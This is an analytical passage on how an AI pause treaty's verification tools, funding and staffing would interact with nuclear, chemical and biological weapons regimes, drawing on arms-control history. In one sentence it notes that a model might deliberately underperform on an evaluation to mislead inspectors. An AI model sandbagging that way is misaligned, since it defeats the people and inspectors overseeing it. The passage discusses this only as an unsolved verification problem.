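All these methods work better when inspectors see more, but the same access could help them spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one computing cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Records that show whether a training run stayed within the limit might also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a war. Better software increases that risk because it can extract more from old records. Governments may respond by releasing less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

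Confidential computing could ease this conflict by letting inspectors test an AI model without obtaining a copy. A protected part of a chip runs only code that the inspectors and the model's owner have both approved, and it hides the data from both. The owner would supply the encrypted model, the inspectors would supply a test, and the chip would return the result with a signed record of the code it had run.

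Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. The owner might also submit a different model from the one in use, so inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the right one. Even a perfectly secure test can mislead inspectors if its questions are poor. A model may also deliberately do badly on an evaluation, which Harack and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

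Two other designs would depend less on the chipmaker. One adds a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The other, proposed by Harack and colleagues, is a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could check samples of each other's work. Daley says inspected governments should also be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He cites an early method that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a state.

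### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. American-Russian treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are large enough to count from outside. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead. Radiation detectors can help, but a detailed reading could also reveal the weapon's design.

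An information barrier measures an object presented as a warhead without revealing the detailed readings. A detector and a simple computer sit inside a sealed case that shows only a green or red light. The computer may test for agreed features, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, though a plain lump of plutonium might pass that test. The alternative is to compare the object with a reference warhead, but the two sides must first agree that the reference is genuine.

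The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has yet used one to count warheads. The main difficulty is that the warheads' owner fears the device will leak the measurements, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch could turn on the green light whatever the device measures. Researchers at Princeton built one around a processor from 1970s home computers, because the processor's designers could hardly have planted a flaw with warhead inspections in mind.

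AI verification would face the same problem on a larger scale, and a pause regime would give governments a reason to fund work on it. Warhead inspectors could borrow tamper-resistant enclosures, methods for checking that a circuit matches its published design, and procedures that let rivals examine hardware together. The AI chips themselves would be less useful to inspectors because they contain billions of transistors and are far harder to check than a simple processor. Confidential computing also would not supply a genuine reference warhead or show that the object in the container came from a particular missile. Inspectors would still need seals and an unbroken record of custody for that.

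So far, AI governance has mostly borrowed from nuclear inspection rather than the other way around. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the most thorough nuclear verification systems. Weaker systems did fail, most notably when inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed secret ones. That limits what an AI regime could offer in return, because most of its new tools would apply to declared chips. The IAEA already does the equivalent work well at declared nuclear sites, and finding secret enrichment plants would still depend on intelligence and short-notice visits.

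### Why the tools suit biology less well

Chip inventories work because a missing chip can be replaced only by manufacturing another, but bacteria multiply on their own. If a culture doubles every half hour and has enough food and space, one cell becomes about 280 trillion in a day. A laboratory could hand over its declared stock, keep an invisible trace and soon have as much as before. Seals make sense only for unusual collections such as the smallpox virus, which officially exists in just two laboratories.

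Satellites can also detect little at a biological facility that has no unusual power supply or cooling. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* mentions thousands of research institutions that an inspectorate might have to cover, and a weapons programme could be hidden in a factory or a university. Inspectors who found the right building would still have trouble establishing its purpose, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

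Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the BWC is impossible for this reason. Besides the technical obstacles, Daley notes, disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls helped defeat the inspection protocol in 2001.

Methods that protect secrets might therefore be the most useful tools biosecurity could borrow from AI. Companies that make DNA to order can already use a cryptographic service from the SecureDNA Foundation to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without exposing the customer's sequence. Better confidential computing could extend such checks to more suppliers and reassure firms that fear losing trade secrets. The checks would catch only people who order from participating companies, so they would miss a government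 that made its own DNA.

| Tool | Nuclear use | Biological use | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories and supply tracking | Accounts of uranium and plutonium already exist; electronic tags could help track enrichment equipment | Tracking of DNA orders and synthesis machines | Cultures grow back, and biological suppliers are numerous |
| Seals and cameras | Already routine; AI research could improve enclosures | Protection of a few fixed collections | They do not show what people do with permitted equipment |
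| Satellite and power monitoring | Search for large undeclared plants | Very little | Small laboratories look ordinary from outside |
| On-site inspection | Measurement and random sampling | Comparison of laboratories with their declarations | Legal and illegal biological work can look the same |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Leads to undeclared sites | Evidence of a programme's purpose | Intimidation and false testimony |
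| Confidential computing | Help with designing information barriers | Private screening of DNA orders | Neither side may trust the hardware or the data it receives |

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Two American-Soviet treaties from the 1970s show how joint technical work can help a stalled agreement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1976 treaty applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Neither had been ratified by the late 1980s, largely because the US government said it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

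Analysts usually estimated an explosion's yield from the seismic waves it produced. The magnitude of these waves is roughly *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *Y* is the yield and *a* depends on the local rock. If *b* is 0.75, an error of 0.3 in *a* changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5. A Soviet test within the limit could therefore appear to break it if American analysts assumed the wrong geology.

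American officials preferred to measure a nuclear test's yield with a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers can calculate the yield from electrical pulses that show how fast the cable is shortening. Soviet officials favoured seismic measurement, which did not bring foreigners so close to their weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other bring its equipment to a nuclear test, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. They measured both explosions with cables and seismic instruments and compared the results.

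The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990 that allowed both methods, and the treaties came into force that December. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control progress. It is harder to say how much it helped, since relations were improving quickly in those years for other reasons. Both countries stopped testing soon afterwards, so the new rules saw little use.

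Technical work was not enough to secure a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers reflected political judgments about acceptable risk rather than seismologists' calculations. Instead of a complete ban, the two sides signed a treaty that allowed underground tests.

Bucknall and colleagues think AI verification is one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to research together. In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, American and Chinese engineers might measure an agreed training run in each other's data centres. If they also tested tamper-resistant hardware, nuclear specialists could reuse the results in an information barrier. But the 1988 experiment helped treaties about the kind of explosions it measured, so it is weaker evidence that a successful AI test would revive talks about warheads.

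### Monitoring at factory gates under the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock. They could X-ray missile canisters and measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

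Inspectors at the gate did not need to see the whole production line, which protected many of the factory's secrets. Monitoring under the treaty ended in 2001, but START also provided for monitoring at Votkinsk, so American inspectors stayed until 2009. According to Baker, the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Tools and habits pass from one agreement to another, at least when the same governments are dealing with similar weapons.

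Chip factories are an obvious place to repeat the method because so few make advanced AI chips. A long-range missile leaves a factory by rail or on a very large truck, but a smuggler could carry several AI chips in a suitcase, so inspectors at the gate would have to check small packages and compare them with production records, including records of faulty chips. This would be closer to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material than to the inspections at Votkinsk. Biology has no comparable place to inspect, because many ordinary suppliers sell the necessary equipment.

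The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. Baker counts such attempted violations as successes for verification because the other side detected them, but detection alone could not make Russia comply or preserve the treaty.

### The OPCW's laboratories for toxins

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, is already building a tool that could serve biological investigations. Toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things produce, so both the CWC and the BWC prohibit their use as weapons. The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged attack, and both that team and the OPCW might need a laboratory that could identify a toxin in a soil or blood sample.

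The OPCW approves laboratories to test environmental samples under conditions that its members first set in 1997 (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). Testing for toxins requires different skills. The OPCW (2023) published advice from a scientific working group on toxins, after an earlier group had found few laboratories able to analyse both small toxin molecules, such as saxitoxin, and large proteins, such as ricin. Standard chemical instruments can usually identify the small molecules, but large proteins also require antibodies and tests of whether the toxin is still active.

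The advisers who reported in 2023 selected nine toxins or families of toxins as the most relevant. Only ricin and saxitoxin are on the CWC's list of chemicals subject to the strictest controls. The advisers thought it impractical for the OPCW to develop its own expertise in all nine, so they proposed an informal network of outside laboratories, with one part-time coordinator each from the OPCW and the UN. The two organisations would use common guidelines and avoid duplicating each other's exercises. The advisers saw no need for a new legal agreement because the OPCW and the UN already had a cooperation agreement.

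In October 2023, the OPCW's director-general at the time accepted the recommendations where feasible (OPCW, 2023). Its staff had already held seven exercises in toxin analysis. OPCW slides from November 2025 still listed the shared network as a recommendation (OPCW, 2025). In October 2026, Britain supported a draft decision to create a laboratory network, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In November, it welcomed the council's unanimous support for a decision to strengthen toxin analysis, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

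The decision therefore came more than three years after the expert advice, even though the two organisations already cooperated and the task was narrow. New threats may also fall outside the list. Britain says that Russia "highly likely" poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, which is not one of the nine toxins. A network that can call on outside specialists is better prepared for such a case than one limited to the two listed toxins.

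An AI body could share verification tools with biosecurity governance where their subjects overlap. The clearest case is a group of trusted laboratories that test whether AI models can help design pathogens. AI inspectors would rely on biologists to write the tests, and biological experts would need the results. Most of an AI body's other work, such as counting chips, does not overlap with the Biological Weapons Convention in this way.

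### The American proposal to verify the BWC with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 and resisted similar ideas since. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the proposal "brilliant" and, Responsible Statecraft reports, suggested that governments write it into international agreements.

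Trump did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament. Washington published no plan afterwards and submitted no paper on the idea to the BWC Working Group in December, although the group's mandate allowed it to consider "possible legally-binding measures" (*Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

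American officials instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect the two when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how to make AI ready for verification and how to maintain confidence in its results. On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of BWC members, despite Peskov's earlier enthusiasm.

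Fluegel, writing shortly before the Geneva meetings, agreed that AI could not solve the verification problem by itself. But he thought diplomats were missing a chance to use Trump's interest in exporting American AI to win support for practical help, such as software that poorer countries could use for their declarations. Little at the December meetings supported this hope, though the more modest uses he proposed remain plausible. AI can compare declarations with scientific papers and trade records, and a mismatch would give governments a reason to ask questions, though it would rarely prove what a laboratory intended.

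Much of this would be lawful under a pause like the one in the MIRI draft. Existing models could keep running, so governments could use them to translate and compare declarations. Engineers could adapt a public model with up to 10^23 operations of further training, and could train a small specialised model without approval. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text or data). A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10^21 operations, just below the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22.

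A pause might make such a tool easier to trust. A scientific adviser from the US Department of Energy told the Geneva audience that new AI systems keep appearing and that their users must be able to rely on them. If governments settled on one model and kept it for years, experts from different countries would have time to test it thoroughly. But the model's weaknesses would also remain in use for longer, and a weapons programme could learn to avoid its checks.

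The draft would restrict the training of a larger verification model. It would ban training above 10^24 operations for any purpose, and supervised runs below that ceiling would still need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors. China could therefore block the training of a system meant to examine Chinese laboratories, and the United States could block one meant to examine American laboratories.

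## Competition for money, inspectors and negotiators

Better tools would reduce the work of AI inspectors, but an AI body would still need money, staff and diplomats. The nuclear, chemical and biological institutions are already short of all three. Governments can find money within a year if they want to, but inspectors take longer to recruit and train. Negotiators are also hard to add quickly, because few diplomats know a particular treaty well and those who do can't cover meetings held at the same time.

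### Budgets and staff in 2026

The IAEA has the most to lose from this competition. Its members approved a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear verification, which is mostly safeguards, receives €171.4 million of this, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. The agency listed another €159.4 million of work that it could do only if donors paid for it.

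The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. John Carlson and John Tilemann, two Australian nuclear specialists, put the number of inspectors at some 800 in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026). The IAEA has usually counted fewer than 400 inspectors, so the larger figure probably includes technicians and analysts.

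The OPCW is much smaller, with a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of its inspectors at about 100. Members approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026, compared with 241 annually before the pandemic. In *Draft Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026-2027*, India regretted the cut and said that the same budget could have paid for all 241.

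The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions. The organisation had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and has a budget of $139.3 million for 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

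The BWC relies on a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officials and an intern. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

| Body | Budget for 2026 | People | Unpaid dues |
|---|---|---|---|
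| IAEA | €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification | Fewer than 400 inspectors | €124.2 million in the accounts for 2025 |
| OPCW | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification | About 100 inspectors | About a quarter of the budget in November 2026 |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 325 staff | About 16 per cent of 2025 dues at the end of that year |
| BWC support unit | About $1.4 million for the whole convention (2020 figure) | 5 officials | Staff contracts almost lapsed in 2017 |

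### Why the money is short

Most of the money in the regular budgets comes from assessed contributions, compulsory dues that members divide among themselves largely according to national income. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database describes Canada's dues to the CTBTO as a legally binding obligation. A government can tie voluntary contributions to a particular project and stop them when it likes.

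In practice, governments can also delay paying their compulsory dues. Carlson and Tilemann point out that the IAEA's only penalty is to take away the vote of a member that falls more than two years behind. The United Nations (2023) reports that some NPT members have owed their share of the cost of the treaty's meetings since 1995.

Large Western contributors, known as the Geneva Group, have pressed UN bodies since the 1980s to stop their budgets growing faster than prices. This policy later hardened into zero nominal growth, under which the budget stays the same and inflation reduces what it buys. The IAEA's staff had asked for an increase to cover expected price rises of 3.8 per cent a year, but members settled on a flat budget for 2026. The draft update for 2027 was also flat. The G-77, a large group of developing countries, described this as another reduction of 3.8 per cent in *The Agency's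 Draft Budget Update for 2027* (2026).

If prices rise at that rate, a flat budget buys about 7 per cent less after two years (1/1.038² ≈ 0.93). Nuclear verification would lose about €12 million a year in purchasing power. The EU (2026) warned that safeguards would probably need more money because the amount of material under inspection keeps growing, but it accepted the flat budget for the sake of consensus. Any increase would also have to satisfy the G-77 (2026), which wants the budget to give equal weight to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments that want more inspections may therefore also have to pay for more cancer treatment and farm projects.

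Late payment made matters worse in 2026. In June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). More than half the members had not paid. Carlson and Tilemann mainly blame the United States and China, whose dues make up 45 per cent of the budget and increasingly arrive late. Grossi gave a similar warning in 2023, when members owed about €220 million, according to *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor*.

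The OPCW's position is more serious. By November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. As of October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million dues, and the OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* quotes her as warning that planned operations might have to stop from 1 January.

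The December pause includes trips to Syria, where inspectors have found large undeclared stocks of chemical weapons. Donors pay for much of this work. Britain has given £3.85 million to the OPCW's Syria fund since the fall of the Assad government, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Donations earmarked for a project evidently give it limited protection when the organisation running it cannot meet its ordinary costs.

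The CTBTO's collection rate fell from about 95 to 84 per cent in 2025, and the UN's 2026 budget is $270 million smaller than its 2025 budget, according to the research institute IISD. No AI body was competing for this money. An AI treaty would arrive when many governments were already trying to pay less to international organisations.

An AI body funded by assessed contributions would probably add to the strain on existing agencies. If it cost €300 million a year and the United States paid the same share as at the OPCW, about 21 per cent, the American bill would be about €64 million, nearly four times its OPCW dues. A foreign ministry with a fixed allowance for international bodies would have to cut something else. The MIRI draft would make the Executive Council's members pay, so the first bills would go to the United States and China, the two governments whose late payments already cause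 problems for the IAEA.

### A levy on data-centre spending

The industry that the AI body would inspect has plenty of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. A levy of 0.1 per cent on that spending would raise about $725 million a year, or roughly €630 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. That is over 40 per cent more than the IAEA's regular budget and nearly four times what the agency spends on verification. The American dues that the OPCW had not received in October, about €13.6 million, equal about eleven minutes of the four companies' planned spending.

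The shortage therefore comes from governments' reluctance to pay into shared budgets. An AI body funded by a levy on the companies would not draw on the dues that governments pay to the IAEA and OPCW. If governments gave these older bodies 3 per cent of the levy, about $22 million, that would more than cover the missing American payment to the OPCW.

Such a levy would be less reliable under a pause, because companies would probably build fewer data centres. If their spending halved, the levy would raise only about $360 million. An annual fee on each declared chip would be steadier, because inspectors must watch existing chips whether or not companies buy more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. But all four technology companies are American, so Congress would have to approve the levy and could later keep the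 proceeds in the United States. China would need to raise its own share.

Defence budgets could also pay for AI inspections. In 1991 the Nunn-Lugar Act allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. That money came from a different part of the federal budget than American dues to the IAEA. Governments that see AI as a military danger might do the same, although their defence ministries would then expect some control over the inspections.

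### How many inspectors an AI body would need

The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on how long they stay at each site. The MIRI draft requires continuous presence at first. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If an inspector spends about 1,650 hours a year on site, after leave, training and travel, each post needs 5.3 people. With two on every shift, perhaps one American and one Chinese, a site needs 10.6. At that rate, 100 large data centres would need about 1,060 inspectors, more than ten times as many as the OPCW has.

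Lighter arrangements need far fewer people. The table assumes that an inspector who travels between sites can spend 100 days a year on inspections. It does not count analysts, interpreters or managers.

| Presence at each site | Inspectors per site | 25 sites | 100 sites | 300 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people day and night | 10.6 | 265 | 1,060 | 3,200 |
| Two people in weekday office hours, with cameras at other times | 2.4 | 60 | 240 | 730 |
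| Four five-day visits a year by a team of four | 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 240 |

Even the figure in the top row may be too low. The United States kept thirty inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, and stationing the same number at each of 100 data centres would take 3,000 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a cheaper system in which sensors and trade records provide continuous monitoring and inspectors mainly follow up anomalies. They found that international inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. AI chips could not be monitored remotely until tamper-resistant equipment was available, so inspections would probably require the most staff in the first years.

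Salaries could cost more than the number of inspectors suggests. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, by the same authors' estimate, while senior engineers who build frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 1,060 inspectors would cost about $138 million a year at $130,000 each, and $530 million at $500,000 each. It would make sense to hire a small group of these engineers and train the other inspectors.

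### Would recruitment drain the older bodies?

An AI body could use much of what nuclear inspectors know about seals, inventories and random sampling. OPCW inspectors are used to working in commercial plants whose owners want to protect trade secrets, and the CTBTO's data division, with 103 staff, processes continuous readings from remote sensors. Few of these staff could tell from a network log whether a cluster was training a model, but they could learn the routine parts of the job faster than most engineers could learn inspection.

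This makes IAEA and OPCW staff attractive recruits for the AI body, and higher pay would make its offers hard to refuse. If the body filled only a tenth of its 1,060 posts from the two agencies, it would take 106 people, slightly more than the OPCW's whole inspectorate.

However, the OPCW already has to let its inspectors go after seven years, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. A staff of 100 inspectors would lose about 14 in an average year. An AI body could hire them without taking anyone the OPCW could have kept, and the prospect of a second career might help the OPCW recruit. But 14 people a year would fill few of the AI body's posts.

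Biosecurity has no international inspectors for an AI pause regime to recruit. The experts in short supply are biologists who can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, and AI companies already compete for them.

A new treaty can also lead governments to train more inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that the United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the INF Treaty. The agency trained inspectors and escorted their Soviet counterparts, and later did the same work under START. In 1998 it became part of a larger Pentagon agency that later handled New START.

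Under a US-China agreement, the two countries would probably inspect each other, as countries did in 95 per cent of the two-party cases that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined. American arms inspectors have had less to do since visits to Russia stopped in 2020, and work on AI could keep some of their skills in use until they were needed for a nuclear treaty again. Whether the older bodies gained or lost would depend largely on how quickly a new body had to hire. Over five years it could train graduates, but if it had to open within months it would need people who already knew the work.

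### The cost of monitoring the Iran deal

The IAEA faced a similar sudden demand in 2015, when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agency estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of its verification spending at the time. Voluntary contributions were to cover the new work at first. By 2017 the regular budget covered €5.2 million, and the agency sought the other €4.0 million from donors.

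Staff were a greater worry than money. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the IAEA's arrangements for monitoring Iran. IAEA officials planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions into an Iran office and to hire and train more. The auditors thought this could cause problems for safeguards elsewhere, because new inspectors need time to become useful.

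The IAEA took on a demanding task, and no public account appears to have identified a missed inspection in another country as a result. This is only modest reassurance, since the agency keeps most inspection details confidential and a few shorter visits could easily go unnoticed. Donors paid for the work because they cared about the result. Flat budgets now reduce verification funding each year by more, in cash terms, than the agency spent on monitoring the Iran deal.

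An AI body would be a harder test because it might need fifty times as many inspectors as the IAEA moved to its Iran office. The IAEA could also choose whom to move and when, whereas an outside employer would hire whoever accepted its offer. The agency's Iran specialists are not free for other work either. The bombing of Iranian facilities in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country, but Carlson and Tilemann say the inspectors are ready to return.

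### Treaty congestion

Treaty congestion is the strain that many simultaneous treaties place on diplomats. The term comes from environmental law, and the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss used it in a 1993 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. She counted close to 900 international legal instruments that dealt at least partly with the environment. New treaties often brought their own secretariats, scientific advisers and regular meetings. Negotiating one typically took four or five sessions of a week or two each, spread over 18 months to two years, and governments were negotiating several at once. Countries with few experts found it hard to take part in all the negotiations, and then had to carry out the treaties they had signed.

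Arms control also takes up many meeting days. The BWC has 18 days of meetings scheduled for 2026. The CTBTO's governing commission and its two working groups met on 31 working days in 2025, even though the treaty is not yet in force. An AI treaty with five two-week sessions over two years would add 25 days a year, more than the BWC's total.

The same diplomats often cover several of these forums. Clare Walsh, who chaired the December 2025 meeting of BWC members, was Australia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms negotiations. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* reports that the Russian, British and American ambassadors to the same conference appealed for money when the BWC's support unit could pay its staff only until the end of April 2017. Meetings also overlap. The IAEA's budget committee met in Vienna in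 the first week of May 2026, while the NPT review conference was under way in New York.

Large delegations can divide up such work, but small ones have to choose, as some did at the BWC Working Group's August session. A country with one arms control specialist in Geneva might prefer the AI talks because they would be newer and more prominent.

Talks between only the United States and China would hardly affect these small missions. The talks would draw on American and Chinese treaty lawyers and verification specialists, who currently have no successor to New START to negotiate. Other countries' delegations would come under strain once the agreement opened to them, most of all if the meetings were in Geneva or Vienna. Governments could reduce the strain by sending people from technology ministries or by paying for extra delegates from poorer countries.

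The later history of environmental law suggests that governments can work under the burden Brown Weiss described. After her article appeared, they concluded treaties on desertification in 1994, trade in hazardous chemicals in 1998 and long-lasting pollutants in 2001, though perhaps more slowly than they would have with fewer talks under way. The chemicals and pollutants treaties now share staff with an older one on hazardous waste, and all three hold their main meetings back to back so that delegates need to travel only once.

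### Private money for nuclear policy

Foundations pay for much of the outside research that nuclear negotiators use, and one of the largest, the MacArthur Foundation, has left the field. It announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear policy after a last round of grants. It had hoped to help end the production of material for nuclear weapons, but an outside evaluation found no realistic path to that goal.

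AI does not appear to have caused this decision. MacArthur announced it well over a year before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI, and its stated reasons concerned its nuclear programme. But AI may make the gap harder to fill. In October 2025 MacArthur joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme on how AI affects society. Nuclear researchers who need new donors can now find more money by switching to AI, which would keep them employed but leave fewer people who understand warhead inspections.

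## Competition for leaders' attention and legislative support

Governments can hire more inspectors, but only a president or prime minister can settle a treaty's hardest disputes and win over reluctant legislators. An AI pause regime would need that help, and so would any serious nuclear agreement. Leaders have little time for this work and limited political capital to win support for difficult agreements at home and abroad.

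### How issues reach a leader's desk

Agenda-setting is the process by which governments choose which problems to work on. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) describes a government as a collection of specialised offices that handle hundreds of problems at once, while presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few. Specialists therefore make policy on most subjects, and that policy changes slowly. Larger changes become possible when a problem gets the attention of the president or legislature.

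In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argues that an issue comes up for decision when leaders recognise a problem, officials have a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These conditions rarely coincide for long, which is why timing matters. Kingdon drew mainly on interviews about American health and transport policy, so his account applies to treaties only by analogy, but the history of arms control offers similar cases.

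A crisis can change a leader's priorities within days. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev enough to revive talks on nuclear testing, and their governments signed a partial test ban the following August. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate on SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles and bombers, and the Senate never voted on it. Both governments still kept to most of its limits for several years.

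A president preoccupied with AI would have little effect on the IAEA's inspections, which specialists run from day to day. A successor to New START is more vulnerable to this distraction because only the US and Russian presidents can decide how many weapons to give up.

### Two models of political capital

In *The President's Agenda* (1982), Paul Light used interviews with White House staff to argue that presidents begin with a stock of political capital and gradually use it up. If he is right, each treaty leaves a president with less capital for the next. Richard Neustadt took a more hopeful view in *Presidential Power* (1960), arguing that a president's influence depends partly on a reputation for getting results, so a success can make other politicians more willing to cooperate.

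Suppose a government has 10 units of political capital, an AI treaty uses 6, and a later nuclear treaty needs 5. If the stock is fixed, the remaining 4 units are too few for the nuclear treaty. If success replenishes the stock, whether the government has enough depends on how the AI treaty fares.

| AI treaty | Units left | Nuclear treaty (needs 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | 10 | Possible |
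| Succeeds, with a fixed stock | 10 − 6 = 4 | Not possible |
| Succeeds and returns 4 units | 10 − 6 + 4 = 8 | Possible |
| Fails and costs 2 more units | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 | Not possible |

Even in the third row, the government ends up with less political capital than it had before. The AI treaty would increase that capital only if success returned more than the 6 units spent. It could also help by reducing the capital needed for the nuclear treaty, for example if legislators had become used to foreign inspectors. The order also matters, because a government that began with the nuclear treaty would have 5 units left and would need to regain at least one before it had enough for the AI treaty.

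Political capital has no unit of measurement, and it may not transfer easily between subjects. A president might persuade a senator to support a chemical weapons ban but have no influence on the same senator's opinion of nuclear testing.

### Chemical weapons and the test ban, 1997–1999

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. President George H. W. Bush's government signed the CWC in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until 24 April 1997. The vote was 74 to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour.

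President Clinton made several concessions to get that result. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty but let it out of his committee. Around the same time, Clinton agreed to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, including a ban on sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used its trade provisions to spread chemical weapons.

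Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate five months later. Helms held it in committee for two years while Democrats demanded a vote. Lott then offered them one at less than two weeks' notice, and they accepted before they had the support they needed. A bipartisan group of 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans refused. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, 48 for and 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it.

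The fixed-stock model predicts this sequence, and one of the earlier concessions, closing the arms control agency, probably did the test ban some harm. The agency's director had been able to argue for treaties directly to the president, and the closure in April 1999 removed that advocate six months before the vote.

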